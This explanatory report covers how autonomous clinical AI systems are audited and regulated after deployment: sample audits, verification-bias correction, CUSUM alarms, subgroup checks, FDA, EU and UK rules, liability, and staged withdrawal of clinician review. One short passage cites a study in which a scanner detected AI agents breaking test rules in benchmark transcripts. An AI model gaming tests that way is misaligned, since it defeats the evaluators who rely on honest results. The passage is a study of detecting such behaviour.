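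The method was tested on six datasets, with the correct labels hidden except for those of the sampled cases. On one set of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels gave the same precision as about 900 randomly sampled ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to errors, while random sampling needed 1.65 times as many labels as the combined method for the same precision. On two datasets, sampling by score alone beat the combined method at some sample sizes. A hospital should therefore test its sampling scheme on past audits before relying on large savings. The method also assumes that every label is correct, but a single clinician's reading may be wrong.

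### Using a second AI to find likely misses

A second AI can label all 60,000 ruled-out cases while people label a small sample. The simplest way to combine the two is to start with the second AI's count of misses and use the human labels to correct it. This approach, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, works poorly when misses are rare.

Suppose the second AI marks 1,000 of the ruled-out cases as suspicious, including 35 of the 50 misses. Its count of 1,000 is 20 times the true number of misses. Re-reading a random 6,000 cases would correct the overcount on average, but the number of false alarms in the sample varies so much that the standard error would be over 90 misses, compared with 21 if the hospital ignored the second AI. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with well-calibrated probabilities would lower the standard error only to 21.

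The second AI is much more useful for choosing which cases people read. If they read all 1,000 suspicious cases and a random 5,000 of the others, they should find 36 misses, and the standard error falls to 13. The random readings are still necessary because the two systems may fail on the same kinds of cases, as the Stanford monitor and the product it checked did.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used a similar design outside medicine. An automated scanner looked for rule violations in records of AI agents taking tests, and people checked about 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each test. Even with flagged records oversampled, the researchers struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity were imprecise. For clinical AI, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* treats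 the shortage of reliable labels as an open problem and suggests research into substitute labels and ways of choosing which cases to label.

### Correcting for patients nobody checked

An audit can badly overstate sensitivity if the hospital doesn't account for how few of the ruled-out patients it checked. In the worked example, clinicians find disease in 950 flagged patients, and the random audit of ruled-out patients finds five more. Dividing 950 by 955 gives a sensitivity of 99.5%, although the true figure is 95%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when patients with a positive result are more likely than others to have the definitive test.

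The standard remedy, which Begg and Greenes proposed, scales up each group by the share of it that was checked:

corrected sensitivity = A ÷ (A + B)

A is the number of flagged patients found to have the disease, divided by the share of flagged patients checked. B is the same calculation for ruled-out patients. Suppose an audit checks all the flagged patients and finds 950 with the disease, then checks 10% of the ruled-out patients and finds 5. A is 950 and B is 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50, so the corrected sensitivity is 950 ÷ (950 + 50) = 95%.

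*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which the bias is much larger. A scan is abnormal in 100 of 500 people. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of the 40 have cancer. The scan's sensitivity appears to be 91% among people who had biopsies, but it is 57% after correction.

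The corrected figure depends heavily on those five people. If only one of the 40 biopsies had shown cancer, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if none had, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test, and found that these measured accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people who all had it. The worked example has the same weakness, because five misses in 6,000 cases are compatible with a true sensitivity from about 89% to 98%.

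The correction also assumes that, among people with the same AI result, those who had the definitive test are typical of those who didn't. This is true in a random audit, but not when the people tested are patients who came back because a lesion had grown, since they are more likely to be ill than other patients the AI ruled out.

In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) applied the correction to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, one had a biopsy, and he had it only because separate software had marked a lesion on his scan. Under the correction, he represented the other 220. The sensitivity estimates barely changed, but this is little reassurance because they depended on one man. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random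 sample of people with negative results.

However, doctors cannot ethically biopsy thousands of apparently healthy people, so most negatives get a weaker check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for positive results than for negative ones overstates both sensitivity and specificity. It cites a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether a clot was found later. Blind re-reading has a similar limit, because disease that both the AI and the reader miss counts as a correct all-clear.

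### Alarms before the end of the year

A hospital need not wait until December to add up its results. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a score after every case and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe its use for surgical complications. For an audit, the rule is

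new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + W)

where W is ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the reader finds a miss and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) otherwise. The normal miss rate is θ₀ and the rate the hospital wants to detect is θ₁. With rates of one in 1,200 and one in 600, each miss adds 0.69 and each correct all-clear subtracts 0.00083, so about 830 correct results cancel one miss. The score can never fall below zero. Without that floor, a long run of good results could hide a later deterioration.

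Surgeons can get quick answers from such a chart because complications are common. In the French data that Cordier and colleagues used, 19% of operations led to a major adverse event. Misses are much rarer, so the chart's speed depends on the sample. The approximate delays below assume that the hospital spreads its 6,000 readings evenly over the year and sets the limit so that false alarms occur about once in 33 years, comparable to the yearly alarm above.

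| Audit | Average time to detect a doubling of misses |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 19 months |
| Mixed | 8 months |
| Highest-scoring cases only | 4 months |

A hospital that accepts a false alarm every ten years can cut the delay for the random audit to about 12 months. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off in 48 simulated runs with clinical risk models. Doubling the chart's alarm limit reduced the number of runs with false alarms from 11 to three, but it also reduced the number of changes detected from 41 of 48 to 38 and roughly doubled the average delay.

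The chart also requires prompt confirmation of whether each result was right. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* considers control charts unsuitable for breast screening because this confirmation comes too late, and *Validation is not enough* lists late outcome data among three recurring problems with clinical AI after deployment. Audit readers can judge a case within days, though with less certainty than a biopsy. Some systems avoid the wait by charting the AI's outputs instead, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* did for chest X-rays. A change in outputs is a sign of drift, but it doesn't show how many findings the AI missed.

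### Rare groups of patients

An audit large enough for the whole service may reveal almost nothing about a small group within it. Suppose 3% of patients in the worked example have dark skin, and the disease is as common among them as in everyone else. Each year the AI rules out disease in 1,800 of them and, at 95% sensitivity, misses an average of 1.5 cases. A random 10% audit would cover 180 of those 1,800 patients a year and find about one miss every seven years.

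If the AI's true sensitivity in this group is 80%, it misses six of these patients a year, and the random audit would have less than a 50% chance of finding any of them. Reading all 1,800 cases would take 90 hours, and an alarm at five misses would then detect the problem 71% of the time. Full review is therefore practical for small groups and may be the only useful audit. Hospitals that use the same software can also pool their results, but they then need to check that the average doesn't hide problems at one site.

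The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug side effects, but it fails with very few patients. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data on DERM, 94 lesions from patients with the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports one cancer and two pre-cancers among them, and DERM referred all three. An exact calculation shows that DERM could still be missing up to 63% of cancers and pre-cancers in patients with these skin types.

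Even a large research collection can contain too few positive cases from a small subgroup to measure sensitivity precisely. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used 217,672 mammograms, of which 7,346 were positive, but only 19 of the positive images came from American Indian or Alaska Native women. The AI's overall sensitivity was 68%, and with 19 images the margin of error around that figure would be about plus or minus 21 percentage points. Kundu and colleagues report that CUSUM charts quickly detected falling performance in weaker subgroups. However, they simulated the flow of patients by drawing repeatedly from the same images, whereas a clinic has to wait for new patients.

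Checking more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If a hospital tests ten groups separately each year, and each test has a 3% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, recommend treating subgroup results as leads and confirming them in a larger sample of that group.

### Finding the cause and acting on it

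A miss rate measures how often the AI fails, but a hospital also needs to know when and why. Liu and colleagues adapted an engineering method to investigate this. Before looking at any results, the auditors describe what the AI is for, map each step from taking the image to treating the patient, and list what could go wrong. They rank each risk by how severe it would be, how often it might happen and how likely staff are to notice it in time. The ranking determines what to test first, but it does not measure whether the system is safe.

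The auditors then examine the errors in three ways. First, they look for features that the errors have in common. In an audit of a system that detects hip fractures, Oakden-Rayner, one of the paper's authors, noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, were over-represented among the errors. Nobody had labelled those patients in advance, so the audit team had to go back and label them all. The error rate was 50% in this group and 2.5% overall.

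The audit should next sample the subgroups in which clinicians already suspect the AI performs poorly. One AI for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain but only 0.77 on those without one, on a standard accuracy scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It had learned to recognise the drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung. An autonomous system with this fault would do worst on patients whose collapsed lung nobody had yet found. A random audit that mixed both kinds of patient would partly hide the problem.

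Auditors can also change the input and see whether the answer changes. This can expose an AI that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, such as one that recognises skin cancer by the pen marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Liu and colleagues count such results as errors even when the diagnosis is correct, because they predict future mistakes.

The cause of an error may lie outside the AI. The first version of DERM labelled three rare cancers as benign. Two of them lay beneath the skin with no visible change on the surface, and the review panel decided that staff should not have sent those lesions for assessment. Retraining the AI would not have prevented these two errors, but better instructions to the staff taking the photographs might have. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all examinations,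 after an upgrade to the mammography machine's software. Setting a new threshold solved the problem. Hospitals should therefore repeat an audit after any update to the AI or the equipment that supplies its images.

If an audit finds a problem, the maker can retrain the AI, change its threshold or narrow its approved use. Hospitals usually can't alter the software, but they can bring back clinician review, exclude the patients for whom the AI fails or stop using it. Each response has drawbacks. For example, excluding a group may leave those patients with slower care, and suddenly withdrawing an AI may leave a hospital without enough clinicians to do the work.

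Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the device. In a milder example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreements between the AI and radiologists rise from 3% to 8% over two audits, which leads to a targeted review and closer monitoring. The audit has to be precise enough to show whether the AI has crossed the limit. With a hard stop at 90% sensitivity, the random audit in the worked example could find five misses and estimate sensitivity at 95%, but still not rule out that the AI's true sensitivity had already fallen below 90%.

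## Who must monitor an autonomous system, and who answers for its errors?

Device law in the United States, the European Union and Britain makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring its product after sale. It does not require anyone to re-read a set share of the cases an AI has ruled out. Hospitals rely mostly on professional guidance, and much of what regulators have published about AI since 2025 consists of proposals or requests for comments.

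### What US law requires after authorisation

The FDA holds AI devices to the same general rules as other devices. Makers must gather feedback from users, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and correct the causes, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Makers usually have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the agency's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death but does not collect details of risks specific to AI.

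Hospitals also have to report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices do not, even though autonomous eye screening is meant for primary care. A family doctor who discovers that a patient lost sight after a negative screening result may tell the FDA but doesn't have to.

The FDA can demand more for particular devices. It can order a surveillance study if a device's failure could seriously harm patients. It can also attach conditions to a whole type of device, as it did for IDx-DR with rules on testing, training and labelling.

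For software updates, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan before authorisation. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the limits it will keep to and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan covers the maker's own changes but not changes at a clinic, such as the purchase of a new camera.

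The FDA has also issued draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. According to RAPS, one group objected in its comments that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after sale and does not clearly outline periodic reports or outside audits.

### Should makers or hospitals do the monitoring?

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions included how to balance human and automated review, according to the law firm Katten. The agency received more than 100 responses, and MedTech Dive describes a split between device makers and users.

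Device makers' associations opposed new duties that would apply to every AI device. AdvaMed, the largest of them, argued that existing quality rules cover surveillance. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. The second argument is weak, because the AI's recall rate at the breast screening site tripled after the mammography machine's software changed, even though the AI itself stayed the same.

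Hospitals and surgeons said that AI makers should monitor their own systems. The AHA pointed out that hospitals often cannot see how a model works, and that rural hospitals may lack the staff to check it. Patients asked for openness about when AI affects their care and when a maker updates it. Andrea Downing, who runs a patients' group, wrote that patients experience an AI's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion, and that little of this appears in the usual reports.

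Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect a rise in errors quickly. In the audit example, a hospital that re-read a random 6,000 ruled-out cases a year took an average of 19 months to notice that misses had doubled, and the AI missed about 80 extra patients in that time. If a faulty update caused the same doubling at 20 such hospitals and each relied on its own audit, the AI would miss about 1,600 extra patients before they noticed. If they pooled their readings and accepted no more false alarms in total than one hospital did alone, they would notice after about two months and 160 extra misses.

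That is a strong reason to give the main job of monitoring to the maker or to a national registry. But pooled figures would hide a fault at one site, and only the hospital can look up what later happened to its patients. The maker therefore cannot monitor the system without data from hospitals, and if a hospital refuses to share its data, the maker has little besides complaints to go on.

A registry run by neither side has another advantage, because a maker has an interest in finding few misses. *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*, from the American College of Radiology (ACR), presents the college's own registry, ASSESS-AI, as a trusted third party. The ACR's council also approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*. A practice parameter sets out good practice for the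 profession and is not law.

### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The paper does not cover non-generative software such as LumineticsCore, but it could matter a great deal for chatbots that treat patients if the FDA decides to regulate them as devices.

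The FDA's discussion paper bases a device's risk on its independence and the harm that a wrong output could do. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: information that points to no particular action, advice to take one, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice alone can also rank as high risk, such as advice on whether a patient with chest pain should go to an emergency department.

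A maker could lower its product's position on the first axis by adding a clinician who approves each action, even if that clinician catches no errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, asks the FDA to consider the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer when grading the consequences of an error. Some credit for a reviewer is reasonable, but in the mammography experiments, readers who could see the AI's output caught fewer than four in ten of its misses. Regulators who give this credit without asking for a measured catch rate will encourage makers to keep full review even where it catches few errors.

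The FDA suggests three kinds of check after a device is sold. One is re-benchmarking, in which the maker periodically repeats the tests the device passed before authorisation. This would reveal a change in the model, including an unannounced update by the company that supplies the underlying language model. It would not reveal a change in the patients or in how staff use the device, because the test cases stay the same.

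Sample-based clinician review is the same as the sample audit, in which independent clinicians look at some of the device's real inputs and outputs. This can reveal problems that no fixed test contains. The third check is monitoring for drift. The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do part of the work, much as Stanford plans for heart-failure agents. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much monitoring a device would need at each level of risk.

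### Can monitoring make up for weaker evidence?

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device if the maker promises stronger monitoring afterwards. The case for this is that nobody can test every question a patient might ask a chatbot, and the model may change after any trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the idea as a balance between checks before and after sale.

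The patients treated before monitoring detects a fault bear the harm. If a device came onto the market with twice the expected miss rate, even the more efficient mixed audit in the earlier example would take about eight months to reveal it, and the AI would miss some 33 extra patients at that one hospital in that time. A larger trial might have prevented this, as might a silent trial, which is one of the FDA's options for testing before authorisation.

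Four months earlier, the FDA had refused a similar exchange. Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, had asked it to exempt several types of software from review before sale on condition that experienced makers monitored their products. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA said the petition gave it no way to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan. The agency also said that, over several years, it had put every application for one type of device on hold, partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results, and that many of those applications came from makers with earlier authorisations.

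The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. It noted that in breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a correct warning from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also cited the limits of monitoring devices after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The refusal and the later question are compatible if the FDA itself reviews the monitoring plan and can enforce it. Under the petition, makers would have judged their own plans. The ACR had asked for much stricter conditions on any exemption, including qualified users and more direct FDA oversight, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, notes that the FDA has long said in guidance that later data can fill some gaps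 in early evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to act on this.

The August paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the ACR called for oversight in proportion to risk. The Chamber of Commerce wanted worked examples and objective criteria for placing a device on the two axes, because otherwise two reviewers might grade the same product differently.

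None of this will bind anyone soon. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, but Covington thinks that could take months or years. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the full approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

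### Does "oversight" in EU law mean reading every case?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use, under a written plan suited to its risk. For a class III device such as DERM, the maker must update a safety report at least once a year. It must report a serious incident within 15 days and a death within 10. It must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, using a method it specified in advance. This rule comes closest to requiring makers to notice a doubling of misses, but they can count only the incidents that somebody has recognised.

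The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Makers must monitor performance after sale, and can combine this with the surveillance they already do. Hospitals must monitor how the system runs, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

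The Act requires human oversight, as Hovda and colleagues understood, but oversight need not mean reading every case. Article 14 requires makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, resist automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it operates.

For one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data, the same article generally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could therefore have required a check of every case for medical devices, but they did not.

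The opposing argument is that nobody can reverse an all-clear they have never seen, so a person must at least have the chance to look at each result before the patient goes home. A hospital seems to meet the wording of Article 14 if it audits a sample of results, investigates alarms, and can stop the AI and recall patients, but no court will have tested this before the duties apply.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives the person the right to ask for human intervention. Reviewing cases on request takes far less time than reviewing all of them.

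### British rules and guidance for hospitals

New surveillance regulations took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers now need a formal surveillance plan and must generally report serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. The rules cover all medical devices and don't specify how large an audit of AI must be.

The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is using its AI Airlock programme to explore what AI needs beyond this. In February 2026 it invited makers, clinicians and NHS bodies to a workshop on three products: a tool that summarises patient records, a skin cancer triage system for pharmacies, and software that helps identify inherited eye disease. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, not the agency's policy.

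Participants discussed when a change to a device is "significant", which can mean that the maker needs a new assessment. They thought that reducing human oversight or increasing automation was more likely to count as significant. If the MHRA adopted this view, the maker of an assistive product could not simply tell hospitals to stop reviewing its results. DERM differs because its certification already covers autonomous use.

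The participants also thought that makers should not use a pre-agreed plan for any change whose effects they cannot adequately monitor. But nobody has yet defined the minimum amount of monitoring, and British law does not yet formally provide for such plans. Another problem is that several small updates can add up to what is in effect a new product.

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance of March 2026 tells each department to name a person responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. Staff should list the AI products in use, decide what to measure, collect the data and act on problems. Keeping this list is a legal duty for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The list must include the current version and the year it was installed, which helps staff find out whether misses began with an update.

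The college also asks hospitals to report incidents to the MHRA independently of the maker. It defines an incident as an event that caused or nearly caused an injury, or that affected a person's treatment or diagnosis. A missed cancer fits this definition even if the software worked as designed. A US maker deciding whether the same miss was a malfunction could more easily conclude that it was not.

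### Laws and payment rules that compel a review

Some rules outside device law do require a clinician. They differ in what the clinician has to look at:

| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal mammography standards | Every mammogram | A qualified physician interprets it and signs the report |
| British radiation regulations | X-rays, mammograms and CT scans | A clinical evaluation of each exposure goes on record |
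| Texas law of 2025 | Diagnosis with AI by health practitioners | The practitioner reviews all records created with AI |
| Illinois law of 2025 | AI in psychotherapy | A licensed professional reviews and approves treatment plans |
| California law in force since 2025 | Health insurers' use of AI | A licensed clinician makes any denial on medical grounds |

The US mammography standards do not allow AITIC's strategy, under which nearly two-thirds of examinations would have no human reader. They also require clinics to follow up positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results, and review earlier images if they learn that a woman they screened has breast cancer. Congress and the FDA already require this audit of human readers, though it need not include a random sample of women with negative mammograms. Regulators could extend the system to AI.

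British radiation law is less explicit. It requires employers to ensure that a clinical evaluation of each exposure is recorded, and it assigns the practical work, including evaluation, to trained people the employer has authorised. The law does not mention AI, but the natural reading is that software cannot be one of those people. On that reading, a hospital could not leave a fifth of its chest X-rays without a person reading them, even though Storey and colleagues' results might suggest doing so.

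However, a radiologist need not do the evaluation. Some hospitals already let the doctor who ordered an X-ray evaluate it, so AI might free radiologists' time without breaking the rule. A screening mammogram has no ordering doctor who could evaluate it. An EU directive also makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including the evaluation of its outcome, so ChestLink's CE mark alone does not settle whether a hospital may leave X-rays unread. These radiation rules do not apply to photographs of eyes or skin.

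The Texas law requires a practitioner to check the record of an autonomous eye test, which means reviewing a short result and perhaps its date, but not necessarily the photographs. A cautious clinic may still have a specialist look at the photographs, because a lawyer might later argue that a proper review included them. More states may follow Texas. Pennsylvania's House has passed a bill on AI in patient care that emphasises physician oversight, according to the American College of Radiology. Lawmakers can also make exceptions, as Utah did when it waived its rules for Doctronic.

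Payment rules, like legal duties, can keep clinicians reading cases that AI could close alone. Medicare pays a professional fee when a radiologist interprets an X-ray. If AI closes the case alone, the hospital saves the radiologist's time but the radiologist earns no fee, so radiology groups that depend on these fees have good reason to keep reading normal films. Autonomous eye screening avoided this obstacle because it has its own billing code.

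### Why clinicians re-read, and whether makers should be liable

Reviewers who may be liable for a miss have good reason to override the AI often. Suppose a missed cancer would do the reviewer harm *L*, through claims, investigations and distress, and a needless referral would do only harm *c*. A reviewer who considered nothing else would refer a patient the AI had ruled out whenever the probability of cancer exceeded *c/L*. If a miss harms the reviewer 1,000 times as much as a needless referral, that threshold is 0.1%. About 0.3% of the cases that DERM ruled out in the independent evaluation contained a cancer, so such a reviewer could justify referring the average patient it ruled out.

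Employers can reduce *L* but not eliminate it. NHS trusts normally pay compensation for their staff's mistakes, but a doctor may face a complaint or an inquiry by the professional regulator. Full review also exposes clinicians to blame for the AI errors they fail to catch. In the audit example, the AI misses the disease in 50 patients a year. If reviewers catch half of these cases, the other 25 patients go home with a disease that a named clinician has also overlooked.

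Saenz and colleagues argued in 2023 that the makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their systems' errors. The AMA had taken a similar position in 2019, saying that these makers should carry medical liability insurance. A clinician who never saw the photographs could not have prevented a wrong result. The maker designed the system, knows its weaknesses and can correct them for every clinic at once. It can also spread the cost of rare errors over all its customers. Clinicians who know they will not be blamed also have less reason to re-read the photographs.

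One of the paper's authors, Abràmoff, founded the company that makes LumineticsCore. The promise helps to sell a product whose main advantage is that no specialist reads the images, and an established maker with insurance may benefit if buyers expect the same promise from its smaller rivals. That interest is a reason to look closely at what the maker would pay for, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

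Liability may be a weak incentive because so few patients find out about a miss. In the eye-screening example, the system misses 64 cases among 10,000 patients. If one in 100 misses led to a successful claim of $300,000, the maker would pay an average of $3,000 per miss. This would add about $19 to the cost of each test, which clinics would notice, but the maker would have little financial reason to look for the other misses. Finding them would still require a legal duty to audit.

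It can also be hard to decide who is responsible for an error. A contract that makes the maker liable for "errors of the AI" might leave the hospital to pay for errors on lesions that staff should not have submitted, such as the two cancers under the skin that DERM labelled benign. The same dispute could arise over a blurred photograph, a patient outside the approved age range or a referral letter that never arrived. A patient may also win a claim years later against a start-up that no longer exists, so insurance matters more than a maker's promise to accept liability.

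Makers object that if they accepted liability for every miss, they would pay in cases where a doctor would not. A doctor who overlooks a very faint lesion is not necessarily negligent, since other competent doctors might have missed it too. For generative AI, the FDA has suggested comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Innolitics. Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how such a standard would fit with liability for harm. If a device matched the median clinician but missed a cancer that the median clinician would also miss, the patient could still have a claim if the contract covered all misses.

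EU law will soon move some of this risk to makers, regardless of their contracts. A new product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The patient may still lose if the maker disclosed that the device misses 13% of disease and the court decides that this is the level of safety people were entitled to expect.

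Sample audits raise a smaller legal problem. If an auditor overlooks a cancer in a sampled case, that patient may have a stronger claim than patients whose cases were never reviewed, because the hospital reviewed her case and still sent her home. Hospitals could protect auditors by agreeing in advance that the employer answers for their mistakes. Otherwise, auditors may become as cautious as second readers, which would leave expert panels with many more disagreements to settle.

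### Who pays for monitoring

Makers pay for the surveillance the law requires and recover the cost through their prices. Hospitals pay for their own monitoring out of general budgets. The Royal College of Radiologists calls funding essential but does not say where it should come from. Medicare pays no separate fee for re-reading a sample of autonomous eye tests. The American College of Radiology has asked the White House for "appropriate payment strategies" for AI, according to Radiology Business' *Monitoring, reimbursement and transparency*.

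At Skin Analytics' price of £17 per second read, re-reading a random tenth of the cases DERM rules out would cost £1.70 per ruled-out case instead of £17, plus the cost of settling disagreements. A clinic that dropped full review could pay for this from the savings, but for a clinic that never had full review, such as a primary care practice with an eye camera, it would be a new expense.

Monitoring is hardest for small sites, because the number of readings needed to detect a given rise in the miss rate depends very little on the size of the hospital. If 6,000 readings are needed, a service that rules out 60,000 patients has to re-read a tenth of those cases, while one that rules out 6,000 has to re-read them all for the same precision.

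A fee on each test could pay for a shared audit, so that each clinic would contribute in proportion to its use. The maker would collect the fee, and a registry would choose the cases and hire the readers. The maker should not do this itself, because it would then control the audit results its sales depend on. Hospitals would still have to supply the images and later diagnoses, and some would want to be paid for that work.

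## How is full review withdrawn in stages, and does that earn trust?

A service can start with clinicians checking every case and let them check fewer as evidence builds up. The usual sequence has four stages:

| Stage | What happens to the AI's result | What clinicians do | Clinician time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent trial | It stays hidden | Treat every patient as usual | None |
| Review before the result takes effect | It waits for approval | Check every case | Little or none |
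| Review afterwards | It takes effect at once | Check every case, ideally within days | Little or none, but patients no longer wait |
| Sample audit | It takes effect at once | Check a chosen fraction | Most of it |

A silent trial, like the NHS chest X-ray study, puts no patient at risk, and the AI can't influence the clinicians it is compared with. A chatbot that interviews patients can't run unseen, but a doctor could interview the same patients separately without knowing what the chatbot recommended.

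Clinicians who review a result before it takes effect can stop an error from reaching the patient. But they usually see the AI's answer, which makes them more likely to overlook what it missed. Reviewing results afterwards takes clinicians just as long. It makes sense as a short test of how the system works when its results take effect without waiting for review, and only where a clinician can still reverse a mistake. For example, a doctor who finds a wrongly renewed prescription after two days can phone the patient and stop the drug, but cannot undo a serious bleed that happened on the first day.

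### What should move a system forward or back

A service should move to the next stage when the evidence rules out an unacceptable error rate. Reaching a set number of cases is not enough, because a poor system can do that as quickly as a good one. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets minimum agreement rates as well as case numbers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree on more than 99%. Monthly random sampling follows.

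These marks allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. The chance of passing depends on how often doctors would agree with the AI in the long run:

| Long-run agreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The review of 1,000 requests is a much harder test, but by then the AI's prescriptions are already reaching patients. An AI at 97% has about a one-in-eight chance of getting to that review by luck.

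A system should also be able to move back to a stage with more review. An alarm in the audit is one reason to do this. Another is a software update, a new group of patients or a new drug on the list, since each makes the earlier evidence less relevant. After such a change, the service can return to full review for the affected cases only.

### How Doctronic's pilot works

A Utah resident who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old label. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. The chatbot then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the database shows a newer prescription at a different dose,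 the case goes to a doctor. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Published accounts of the review plan conflict. The best guide is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". It has three phases:

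1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed text has a single total for all classes, but the state has since amended it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of drugs now leaves phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

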